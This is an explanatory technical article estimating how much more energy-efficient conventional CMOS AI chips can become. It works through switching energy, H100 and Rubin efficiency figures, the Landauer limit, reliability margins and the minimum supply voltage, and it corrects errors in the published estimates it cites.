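# How much more energy-efficient conventional AI chips can become before physical limits

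## Energy per operation and what efficiency headroom means

A computer chip's energy efficiency is the amount of computation it performs per joule of electricity. Nearly all digital chips, including those that train and run AI systems, use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, which builds logic from complementary pairs of silicon transistors. CMOS chips have become many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient. Supply voltage, wire capacitance, the energy needed to access memory, and heat now limit further gains.

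Estimates of the remaining improvement range from about 10-fold to about 1,000-fold. They differ partly because researchers disagree about physics and engineering, and partly because they start from different chips and count different kinds of operation. The size of the remaining improvement determines how much computation a given supply of electricity can support. Some writers link that amount of computation to whether AI could ever give an overwhelming strategic advantage to whoever controls it, or to the AI itself.

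### How a CMOS gate spends energy

A CMOS circuit represents a 1 by holding a node (a stretch of wire and whatever it connects to) at the supply voltage V, and a 0 by holding it at ground. In the simplest gate, the inverter, two transistors share one input and one output. When the input is low, one transistor connects the output node to the supply, raising it to V. When the input goes high, that transistor shuts off and the other connects the node to ground. In either steady state, one transistor is off and blocks current from supply to ground, so an ideal gate draws current only while its output changes.

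Changing a node's voltage takes energy because the node has a capacitance C, which comes from the wire and the inputs of the transistors it drives. To raise the node to voltage V, the supply delivers a charge of CV at that voltage, which takes CV × V = CV² of energy. The node stores half of this energy, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor that carries the current. When the node later falls to ground, the stored half becomes heat in the partner transistor. A full cycle therefore uses CV², or ½CV² per transition. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), written by researchers at Epoch AI, starts from the per-transition form.

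This result does not depend on the transistor's resistance. A transistor with lower resistance charges the node faster but produces the same heat, as long as the circuit switches the node abruptly between supply and ground. The energy therefore depends only on the capacitance C and the square of the voltage V, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, a clock speed of 1.83 GHz and a rated power of 700 W, according to Ho and colleagues. It therefore uses 700 ÷ 1.83e9 = 3.8e-7 J (3.8 × 10⁻⁷ J) per clock cycle. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, a typical share according to Ho and colleagues, each of those 8 billion switches uses about 4.8e-17 J, or 48 attojoules. At the roughly 0.7 V of current chips, this corresponds to a capacitance of about 1e-16 farads per switch. This average is crude because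 it attributes all 700 W to switching transistors, including the power used for everything else.

Leakage is the other main loss. A transistor that is off still passes a small current I, which turns I × V joules into heat every second, whether or not the chip is computing. Switching energy depends on how many nodes change, while leakage depends on how many transistors have power and for how long. Leakage also varies enormously with the type of transistor. Ho and colleagues take a figure of 10 nanoamperes per transistor from published measurements, at which 80 billion transistors at 0.65 V would leak 520 W, most of an H100's power budget. With a low-leakage figure for FinFETs, in which the channel stands up as a fin and the gate wraps around it, they get about 0.01 W for the whole chip. Lowering the voltage reduces switching energy but slows the transistors, so they leak for longer during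 each operation.

### Counting operations per joule

AI workloads consist mostly of multiplications and additions on floating-point numbers, which store a value as a set of digits and an exponent. One such multiplication or addition is a FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s), and its efficiency is the number it performs per joule of energy (FLOP/J). A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP/J.

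The H100 performs 989e12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic at 700 W, which is 1.4e12 FLOP/J, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. At 48 attojoules per switch, each operation takes roughly 15,000 switches. Efficiency can therefore rise through less energy per switch or fewer switches per operation, and the two have quite different limits.

A chip's FLOP/J figure depends on several conventions, including the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store a number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation. An FP4 operation therefore takes less work than an FP16 operation, so a chip's FLOP/J rises with a narrower format even if its transistors haven't improved.

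Ratings also differ in how they treat sparsity. A dense rating counts only the operations the chip carries out, while a sparse rating also counts those it skips because one of the numbers is zero or close to it. The usual scheme is the 2:4 format, which keeps two values out of every four. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes its use in Rubin, the successor to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8, with a footnote saying that the values are half as large without sparsity. A single comparison can mix the two kinds of rating, as when NVIDIA's Rubin datasheet of June 2026 projects a tenfold gain in output per megawatt for a Rubin server in sparse mode over a Blackwell server in dense mode.

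The printed speeds also assume that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Real programs wait for memory and for other chips, so they reach only a share of the peak, called utilisation. At an illustrative utilisation of 40 percent, an H100 that still drew its full 700 W would deliver 5.7e11 FLOP/J instead of 1.4e12. Actual power can also differ from rated power, which NVIDIA defines in its documentation for data-centre operators as a level for planning cooling and electrical supply and "not a prediction of observed workload power".

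### The baseline

The table gives dense peak efficiency for the H100 and Rubin, and each cell shows the division. The speeds and the H100's power come from NVIDIA's two datasheets.

| Chip and power | FP16 (FLOP/J) | FP8 (FLOP/J) | FP4 (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 0.989e15 ÷ 700 = 1.4e12 | 1.979e15 ÷ 700 = 2.8e12 | no FP4 rating |
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 4e15 ÷ 1,800 = 2.2e12 | 17.5e15 ÷ 1,800 = 9.7e12 | 35e15 ÷ 1,800 = 1.9e13 |
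| Rubin, 2,300 W | 4e15 ÷ 2,300 = 1.7e12 | 17.5e15 ÷ 2,300 = 7.6e12 | 35e15 ÷ 2,300 = 1.5e13 |

The Rubin rows are less certain than the H100 row. NVIDIA marks the Rubin specifications as preliminary. The power figure is the least certain input because the datasheet doesn't list the chip's power, and 1,800 W appears only in footnotes to performance charts for the NVL4, a four-chip system. For FP4 performance, the table uses the dense rating of 35 petaFLOP/s rather than the better-known sparse rating of 50.

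Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unconfirmed analyst report that NVIDIA raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 W to 2,300 W. Both numbers may be right, because NVIDIA defines two power settings, MaxP for the highest power and MaxQ for the best performance per watt. It gives 227 kW as the MaxP rating of a rack of 72 Rubin chips. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, a weaker source, lists about 230 kW for MaxP and 190 kW for MaxQ. That 40 kW difference is about 560 W per chip, close to the 500 W difference between the two reported ratings. If the peak speeds belong to the higher setting, the last row is correct, and Rubin's efficiency is about a fifth lower than the 1,800 W row suggests.

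### Headroom from where, in what, to what

Headroom is the factor by which FLOP/J can still rise, and it depends on the starting chip, the number format and the assumed ceiling. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional CMOS can reach at most 4.7e15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. "Conventional" here means digital chips that turn the energy stored on each switched node into heat and keep memory separate from logic. To compare this ceiling with the H100, they assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then uses 16 times the energy of an FP4 operation, so the ceiling becomes 4.7e15 ÷ 16 = 2.9e14 FP16 operations per joule. Dividing by the H100's 1.4e12 gives their headline headroom of 207-fold.

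The same rule puts the FP8 ceiling at a quarter of the FP4 ceiling, or 4.7e15 ÷ 4 = 1.2e15. Measured in FP8, the H100's headroom is about 420-fold, twice the headline figure, although the chip and the physical limits are the same. Rubin's headroom at 1,800 W is about 130-fold in FP16, 120-fold in FP8 and 240-fold in FP4. Dividing the FP4 ceiling by the H100's FP16 efficiency would mistakenly mix formats and give more than 3,300-fold.

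These figures differ because real chips do not follow the square rule. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's speed but multiplies Rubin's by 4.4, and going from 8 to 4 bits doubles Rubin's speed. Those ratios reflect how much chip area NVIDIA's designers gave each format as well as what the arithmetic requires.

### One switch, one chip, one data centre

The word "limit" can also refer to three different objects. For a single switch, it means the least energy that can change a bit and keep it reliable. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 2.9e-21 J for erasing a bit at room temperature, and the H100 averages 48 attojoules per switch, about 17,000 times that minimum. This ratio does not measure a chip's headroom, because it leaves out the wires and the number of switches an operation needs.

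The efficiency limit for a whole chip depends on the energy used by each switch, the energy used by the wires, and the number of each per operation. Ho and colleagues' ceiling is a limit of this kind, which is different from a limit on speed. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, for example, forecasts that the speed of chips of the present type will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, outside their specialised matrix units. Rubin's 1.3e14 FLOP/s is already in that range. But the forecast is based on transistor size and the number of cores and doesn't account for power, so a chip could reach the predicted speed and still have room to do the same work with less energy.

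In a data centre, the hardware around the chips also uses energy, so fewer operations are done per joule. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, a server with eight Rubin chips, draws about 24 kW and reaches 280 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4. That is 1.2e13 FLOP/J, compared with 1.9e13 for the chip alone at 1,800 W. The 72-chip rack at its full 227 kW reaches 2,520e15 FLOP/s ÷ 227,000 W = 1.1e13 FLOP/J. Cooling, power conversion and downtime outside the rack reduce efficiency further. In an example from NVIDIA, a site that takes 100 MW from the grid has 60 MW left for AI work. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the chips' own share at less than half, and a December 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts it at about 40 percent. NVIDIA's 60 MW probably also includes the processors and networking around the AI chips, which would explain most of the difference.

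Site-level ratings can overstate efficiency by adding up peak speeds that the site could not sustain all at once. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, ServeTheHome reported, NVIDIA rated a 100 MW Rubin site at 1.4e21 FLOP/s for FP4 training. That is 1.4e13 FLOP/J, which is better than the rack on its own. The rated speed corresponds to 40,000 chips, or about 556 racks, which at 227 kW each would need 126 MW before any cooling. The rating relies on software that shares power among the racks and assumes they will not all run at full power together.

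Customers want useful output, such as generated text, and the amount produced per joule can grow faster than FLOP/J when memory and links between chips improve. A limit on FLOP/J therefore does not set a limit on useful work. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those figures are totals over all installed chips, not efficiencies, but they show that the two measures can grow at different rates within a single year.

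### The trend so far

Moore's law and Dennard scaling drove the historical gains. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Dennard scaling explains why the smaller transistors also used less energy. The energy of a switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. If every dimension and the supply voltage shrink by a factor k, capacitance falls by k and voltage squared by k², so the energy falls by k³. For a typical generation, k is about 1.4, and the energy falls by a factor of about 2.7. In the mid-2000s voltage largely stopped falling, and a shrink at constant voltage reduces the energy only by a factor of k, or about 1.4.

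Koomey's law describes the combined result. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per joule every 1.5 years (59 percent a year) from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years (29 percent a year) since. The early record includes vacuum tubes, so not all of the improvement came from CMOS.

AI chips have done somewhat better than the later rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled about every two years. It also listed Meta's in-house MTIA chip at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/J in FP16, which nearly matches Rubin in that format two years earlier. The newest statement of the trend, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), repeats the 40 percent a year but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, whereas 40 percent annual growth would double efficiency in 2.1 years. In its example, NVIDIA's B200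 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which works out to 32 percent a year and falls between the two rates.

At those two doubling times, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 16 or 21 years from 2022 if the trend holds. The baseline table gives a reason to doubt that it will. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin at 1,800 W, efficiency rose 3.4-fold in FP8, or 36 percent a year, but only 1.6-fold in FP16, or 12 percent a year. Moving from FP16 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin would give a 14-fold gain, but a factor of nearly nine comes from the narrower format. Epoch AI judges that formats have little or no room left to shrink.

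## The Landauer limit and the energy of a reliable switch

The thermodynamic minimum of about 2.9e-21 J applies only to erasing a bit. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer explained why erasure must produce heat. A reliable switch in a conventional chip needs roughly a hundred times as much energy, for a different reason.

### What erasing a bit means

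Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. Suppose a machine has to leave the particle in the right well. If the particle is known to be on the left, the machine can push it over the barrier and slow it on the way down, recovering the energy it used. If the particle is known to be on the right, the machine does nothing. In principle, neither procedure uses any net energy, but the two are different, and a computer normally applies the same procedure whatever the data.

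Without friction, no single procedure can bring the particle to the target well from both starting points. The laws of mechanics also work in reverse, so such a procedure run backward would have to take the particle from a single state to two different places. Friction lets the particle settle in the target well wherever it began, but it also produces heat.

Resetting a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings, at temperature T, must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K this is 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9e-21 J. Ho and colleagues give kT ln 2 as 4e-21 J, but that is the value of kT.

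Erasure in this sense includes logic operations that lose information about their inputs, as well as deleting stored data. Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs. In one of his examples, a machine overwrites three bits p, q and r with r, r and (p AND q). Eight equally likely starting states lead to four final states, two with probability 1/8 each and two with probability 3/8 each. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 1.81 bits, so the minimum heat is 1.19 × kT ln 2 = 0.82 kT. Landauer printed 1.18 kT, apparently because he counted the entropy in bits and left out the factor ln 2.

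The minimum energy needed to reset a bit is lower when the data are predictable, because a reset destroys less information if one value occurs more often than the other or if successive bits are correlated. Landauer added that a machine can save this energy only if its designer knows the pattern and tailors the reset to it.

### What the bound leaves out

A logic step that discards no information has no minimum energy requirement. In the 1950s, Landauer (1994) recalled in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, it seemed natural that every step should require about kT of energy, so that the signal stood out from thermal noise. In 1961 he argued instead that the minimum applies only to discarding information. He doubted then that a useful machine could avoid erasure, since it would fill up with intermediate results. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that a machine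 can clear those results by reversing its own steps, which is the basis of reversible logic. By 1991, Landauer's *Information is Physical* stated that a computer has no unavoidable energy requirement per step.

The bound also does not depend on speed, but a device can approach kT ln 2 only by working very slowly. Landauer analysed a two-well bit in which faster switching requires more heat per switch, and speed rises exponentially with the energy. In a second model, where a particle drifts along a line with no barrier, speed rises only in proportion to the energy. The extra energy needed for faster switching therefore depends on the device. Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, an unreviewed preprint, adds leakage, which uses more energy the longer an operation takes.

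The Landauer limit also doesn't account for distance. Moving a bit across a chip erases nothing, but charging the wire takes energy. Landauer expected the practical limits on computers to come from the need to access each logic element, and he warned that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments have since come close to the Landauer limit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, built a one-bit memory from a silica bead about 1 micrometre in radius, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two energy wells that could hold the bead. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells exceeded 8 kT, and the bead would stay in one well for about 3,000 seconds on average.

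To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, then stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. They repeated each version a few hundred times and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat fell and levelled off at kT ln 2. They counted only the heat from the dragging force, because the other contributions should average to zero.

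The erasure put at most about 95 percent of the beads in the chosen well. The theoretical minimum for such an incomplete erasure is 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect one. Most failures happened after the force had stopped, while the barrier was rising. With a strong enough force, every bead was in the chosen well when the force stopped. Bérut and colleagues treat the success rate at that moment as the relevant measure because the force produced the heat.

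Other groups have tested the bound with different equipment. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, measured the work needed for erasure rather than the heat released, and again found a minimum of kT ln 2. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) reports both work and heat for the same erasures. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) brought the test closer to practical hardware. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, came near the limit with a micro-mechanical device. The references in *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time* (2021) include later tests on a single atom and a molecular magnet.

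These results support the bound, but they don't show that a fast computer could work near it. Bérut and colleagues took one second to lower the barrier and another to raise it, while a chip running at 1 GHz has a billionth of a second per cycle.

### From erasures to operations per joule

At room temperature, one joule can erase at most 1 ÷ 2.9e-21 = 3.5e20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, uses the rounded figure of 3e20 to estimate how far chips could improve. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10 erasures. The limit is then 3e20 ÷ 10 = 3e19 FLOP/J, which is 3e6 times the 1e13 FLOP/J of a current chip, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude higher.

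The starting point is reasonable, since Rubin reaches 9.7e12 FLOP/J in FP8 at 1,800 W. The gap would be 7 orders of magnitude from the H100's 2.8e12 FLOP/J. The figure of 10 erasures is much harder to defend for a conventional chip, because a multiplier produces many intermediate bits and overwrites them all.

van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference*, provide the means to count them. These Qualcomm researchers estimated the size of arithmetic circuits in equivalent two-input gates, with an AND gate counting as 1, a half adder (which adds two bits) as 3 and a full adder (which adds three) as 7. By their formulas, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 64 AND gates, 49 full adders and 7 half adders:

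64 × 1 + 49 × 7 + 7 × 3 = 428 gates

Adding the product to a 27-bit running total takes another 26 × 7 + 3 = 185 gates. The multiplication and addition together need 613 gates, or about 300 per operation. Floating-point numbers need more gates. An FP8 format with 4 exponent bits takes 53 percent more gates than 8-bit integers if the running total is a 16-bit number, and 183 percent more if it is a 32-bit number.

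*Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) gives a separate rough estimate of 296 to 325 gate-level operations for an FP8 multiplication and 584 for FP16. Even the paper's approximate method, which replaces multiplication with additions, takes about 157 operations in FP8. Narrower numbers don't make the premise true either. The 4-bit multiplier on which Ho and colleagues base their estimate has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (56 gates) and 4 half adders (12 gates), for a total of 84 gates.

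If each gate overwrites one bit per operation, an 8-bit operation erases about 300 bits. The limit becomes 3e20 ÷ 300 = 1e18 FLOP/J, which is 5 orders of magnitude above 1e13 FLOP/J instead of 6.5. One bit per gate is an approximation, because the loss depends on the type of gate and on how many other gates use the same inputs.

Forethought's count does have a physical meaning. All the intermediate bits in a multiplier follow from its 16 input bits, so together they hold at most 16 bits of information. A circuit that used those dependencies could clear its intermediate results with almost no energy and dissipate energy only for the 8 bits it loses. But ordinary gates overwrite each node without regard to the others, and a circuit that undid its intermediate steps would be using reversible logic. Forethought presents 3e19 FLOP/J as a limit for non-reversible computing, but this is about 30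 times too high for ordinary gates. Ho and colleagues' ceiling for conventional CMOS, 1.2e15 FLOP/J in FP8, is more than four orders of magnitude below Forethought's figure.

### Why a dependable switch needs tens of kT

Even 1e18 FLOP/J assumes that each gate uses only kT ln 2, and an irreversible switch working at that energy would be useless. In Landauer's two-well model, the machine switches a bit by making the target well lower than the other by an energy E. The particle falls into the target well and E becomes heat. However long the machine waits, thermal motion leaves on average exp(-E/kT) particles in the wrong well for each particle in the target well. At E = kT ln 2, that ratio is one to two, so a third of the switches fail. When E is many times kT, the failure rate is almost exactly exp(-E/kT).

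A chip makes so many switches that it needs an extremely low error rate. Take a chip with 3e11 transistors, a little under four times as many as the H100, and let a tenth of them switch in each cycle at 1 GHz. Five years is 1.6e8 seconds, so over that time the chip makes

3e11 × 0.1 × 1e9 × 1.6e8 ≈ 5e27 switches.

To expect fewer than one error, exp(-E/kT) must be below 1 ÷ 5e27, so E must be at least kT × ln(5e27), or about 64 kT. At 300 K, this is 64 × 4.1e-21 = 2.6e-19 J, or 92 times the Landauer limit. At 75°C, a more realistic temperature for a working chip, 64 kT is about 3.1e-19 J.

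The result barely depends on the assumptions, because the energy grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches. Keeping a million such chips free of errors for five years would take 78 kT per switch, while allowing one error per second on each chip would lower this to 45 kT. Landauer also identified two other sources of error, switches that don't have time to finish and stored bits that decay. He showed that at least one of these is always larger than the error calculated here, so 64 kT is optimistic for his model.

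Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, reach a similar scale from the transistor itself. A transistor switches by raising and lowering an energy barrier in its channel, the path along which current flows. For the transistor to conduct r times better when on than when off, the barrier must change by at least kT ln r per electron, which is about 14 kT for a ratio of a million. They estimate that the energy of a single channel falls to about 30 kT in 2028 on the industry's roadmap. A whole logic node needs 30 to 40 times the energy of its channels because of its wires, the gates it drives and other overheads.

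Thermal noise sets the minimum energy of a signal, but conventional gates turn that energy into heat only because they switch abruptly. Frank and Edwards stress that other circuits could recover most of it.

Current chips are still well above the noise limit. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) put the energy use of computers at 100 to 10,000 times a limit of roughly kT per operation. The H100 uses a rough average of 48 attojoules per switch, which is about 12,000 kT, or about 180 times the 64 kT derived above.

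### Published minima and error correction

Ho and colleagues found estimates from about 3e-20 to 6e-19 J per switch in three earlier analyses, or about 7 to 145 kT. The 64 kT figure falls well within this range. At 7 kT, roughly one switch in 1,400 fails, so the example chip would make about 2e16 errors per second. At 145 kT, thermal noise would practically never cause an error.

Ho and colleagues use a range of 3e-20 to 1e-18 J in their model. Its geometric midpoint is 1.7e-19 J, or about 42 kT, and at that energy the example chip would make about 20 errors per second. They multiply their mistaken value for kT ln 2 by 10 to 100 to allow for reliability, but the mistake hardly matters here because they take the model's range from the earlier analyses.

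The low end is achievable only if a chip can correct its errors or tolerate them. In the simplest case, correction uses more energy than it saves. Suppose a circuit has three copies of every switch and takes a majority vote. The result is wrong only if at least two copies fail, so a failure rate of p per copy gives an overall rate of about 3p². To be as reliable as the 64 kT switch, each copy needs about 32 kT. The three copies use 97 kT between them, before counting the voting circuit, which must itself be reliable. A single switch can reach the same reliability with less energy because each additional 2.3 kT cuts its error rate tenfold. Landauer made the same point about memory in 1961, noting that a slightly larger storage element is preferable to redundancy and complicated codes.

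Better schemes can share the overhead of checking among many bits. In *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*, one of the three earlier analyses, Agarwal, Cook and colleagues looked for the combination of smaller signals and error correction that uses the least energy per operation. Their new correction methods roughly halve the limit compared with existing methods. They expect the overhead to grow as signals shrink further.

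Tolerating errors might save somewhat more energy. If an AI model could work with one wrong result per million operations, and each operation depended on 300 switches, a switch could fail once in every 3e8 uses. That needs about 20 kT, less than a third of 64 kT. But only the arithmetic could run this way, since a single error in the circuits that control the chip or address its memory could ruin a whole computation.

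Reliability therefore requires far more energy than the erasures do. If half of the 300 gates in an 8-bit operation change their output each time, the 150 switches use 3.9e-17 J at 2.6e-19 J each. The limit is then about 2.6e16 FLOP/J, 3.4 orders of magnitude above 1e13. With error-tolerant switches at 20 kT, it would be about 8e16 FLOP/J. Both limits assume gates that can run on signals this small, and exclude any additional energy for wires or memory.

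## Supply voltage, leakage and the removal of heat

The H100's average switch uses about 180 times the energy needed to overcome thermal noise. Lowering the supply voltage would close much of that gap, because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage. At 0.2 V instead of today's 0.7 V, each switch would use (0.7 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 12 times less energy. But the voltage has fallen little since the mid-2000s, because the voltage range a transistor needs to turn on and off depends on temperature, not on its size.

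### How sharply a transistor turns off

Thermal motion always carries a few electrons over the energy barrier that turns a transistor off, and cutting this leakage current tenfold takes a barrier higher by kT ln 10. A voltage V on the gate can change the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so the gate voltage must drop by at least

(kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.303 ≈ 60 mV

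at 300 K. This figure, in millivolts per tenfold change in current, is the subthreshold swing. The quantity kT/q is the thermal voltage. At 75°C the best possible swing is 69 mV, so a hot chip turns off less sharply than a cool one. Real transistors also fall short of the ideal, because some of the gate voltage does not reach the channel. For the 0.18-micrometre technology of the early 2000s, Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, give a typical swing of 90 mV.

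Current rises exponentially with gate voltage up to the threshold voltage, where the channel begins to conduct well, and much more slowly above it. The threshold has to be high enough to keep leakage low, and the supply voltage has to exceed it by enough to charge the next node quickly. Lowering the supply voltage alone therefore slows the chip, and lowering the threshold by 60 mV to recover the speed raises leakage tenfold.

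For decades designers could ignore this trade-off. *Energy efficiency limits of digital circuits based on CMOS transistors* (Alon, Liu and Kuhn, 2015) explains that leakage was so small that they could lower the threshold voltage along with the transistor's dimensions without a significant penalty. Robert Dennard had predicted that this would end because the thermal voltage does not shrink with the transistor, and it ended in the early 2000s. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power when transistor features measured 1 micrometre to about 10 percent at 100 nanometres.

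Some forecasters expected leakage to become the largest part of a processor's power by the late 2000s, but FinFETs and a halt to threshold scaling prevented that. A 2014 processor design cited by Ho and colleagues lost less than 2 percent of its energy to leakage. The industry also expected supply voltage to keep falling, and a 2002 roadmap reproduced in MIT course notes shows it dropping to nearly 0.4 V within ten years. Two decades later it was still about 0.7 V, and the 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap projects a drop only to 0.6 V.

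The newest transistors work better at low voltage than older ones. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips, presents its N2 generation as especially good below 0.6 V, with 20 percent more speed. Going from 0.7 V to 0.6 V reduces switching energy by a factor of only (0.7 ÷ 0.6)² = 1.4.

### The lowest voltage at which logic works

With an ideal swing of 60 mV, a supply of V millivolts can produce an on/off current ratio of at most 10^(V/60). The table gives that ratio for several voltages, and the energy of the H100's average switch at each voltage if its capacitance stayed the same.

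| Supply voltage | Best on/off ratio at 300 K | Saving in switching energy | Energy per average switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | set mainly by the threshold | 1 | 12,000 kT |
| 0.5 V | set mainly by the threshold | 2 | 5,900 kT |
| 0.2 V | 10^(200/60) ≈ 2,000 | 12 | 950 kT |
| 0.1 V | 10^(100/60) ≈ 46 | 49 | 240 kT |
| 36 mV | 10^(36/60) ≈ 4 | 380 | 31 kT |

The falling ratio of on-current to off-current is a more immediate obstacle to lowering the supply voltage than thermal noise. At 0.1 V, a transistor that is supposed to be off passes 2 percent of the current of one that is on. At 0.2 V, the average switch would still carry 15 times the 64 kT of energy needed to keep a chip free of thermal errors for five years.

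The absolute minimum comes from a requirement that every logic gate must meet. Signals degrade as they travel, so each gate has to restore them, which means that a small change at its input must cause a larger change at its output. For an inverter whose transistors both work below threshold, this gain at the midpoint of the transition is

(exp(V ÷ 2(kT/q)) − 1) ÷ m,

where m is the actual swing S divided by the ideal swing, ln 10 × kT/q. Setting the gain to 1 and solving for V gives the formula that Richard Swanson and James Meindl published in 1972:

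V_min = 2(kT/q) × ln(1 + S ÷ (ln 10 × kT/q)).

An ideal transistor has m = 1, so V_min is 2 × 25.9 mV × ln 2 = 36 mV. Ho and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, which would give about 103 mV. Zhai and colleagues include it, which gives the 36 mV that both papers report. The error does not affect the rest of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

A node holding one electron's charge at V_min would store an energy of half that charge times V_min, which is exactly kT ln 2, the Landauer limit. Meindl and Davis (2000), in *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*, derived kT ln 2 as the minimum switching energy in two ways, first for an ideal transistor in a CMOS inverter and then by treating a wire as a noisy communication channel. But real nodes hold far more than one electron. The H100's average node, with a capacitance of about 1e-16 farads,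 would hold around 22 at 36 mV.

Zhai and colleagues calculated a minimum supply voltage of 48 mV for their technology, which has a 90 mV swing. A simulated chain of inverters worked at 48 mV, although its internal signals varied by less than 30 mV. Zhai and colleagues did not recommend running a chip at that voltage, because noise and small differences between transistors would disrupt it. Ho and colleagues also reject 36 mV for practical devices, because correcting the errors caused by an on/off ratio of 4 would probably cancel the energy saved by the low voltage.

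### Where a lower voltage stops saving energy

Lowering the supply voltage stops saving energy long before logic stops working. Below the threshold voltage, the on-current falls exponentially as the supply voltage drops, so the circuit takes exponentially longer to finish, and all its transistors leak for that whole time. The leakage energy per operation grows while the switching energy shrinks, and their sum reaches a minimum at some voltage.

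Zhai and colleagues worked this out for a chain of n inverters. Let a be the activity, the average number of times a node switches per clock cycle, and let v be the swing divided by ln 10. With their fitted constant of 2.1 for gate delay, the energy per cycle is proportional to

V² × (a + 2.1 × n × exp(−V/v)).

The first term in the brackets is switching and the second is leakage. In their example, 50 inverters all switch once per cycle, and a swing of 90 mV makes v equal to 39 mV. The expression is then smallest at a supply voltage of 199 mV, and the two terms are equal at 182 mV. Their circuit simulation put the minimum at 200 mV and the crossover at 180 mV, so the formula describes the chain well.

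The threshold voltage does not appear in the formula. Raising it cuts leakage current but slows the circuit in the same proportion, so the leakage energy per operation does not change. Below threshold, transistors made less leaky in this way therefore lower the minimum energy only if their subthreshold swing also improves. The minimum also depends on how long the chain is and how often its nodes switch. In a longer or less active chain, more transistors leak for each one that switches, so the best voltage is higher.

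A rough version for a modern chip uses the ideal 60 mV swing (v = 26 mV), the same 50 gates in a row, and the typical activity of one tenth. The formula then gives these results:

- At 0.2 V, leakage adds 49 percent to the switching energy, and the net saving compared with 0.7 V is 12.25 ÷ 1.49 = 8.2-fold.
- At 0.1 V, leakage is 23 times the switching energy, and the net saving is 49 ÷ 24 = 2-fold.
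- The best voltage is 0.21 V, with a saving of just over 8-fold.

The better swing of modern transistors and the lower activity of a whole chip roughly offset each other, so the optimal voltage stays near 0.2 V. A circuit in which every node switched in every cycle could run at 0.13 V and cut energy use about 17-fold. Dense arithmetic arrays are busier than the rest of an AI chip, so they may come closer to that than the average figure implies. The calculation assumes that leakage at 0.7 V is negligible and uses a delay constant from a technology more than twenty years old, so it is accurate to within perhaps a factor of two.

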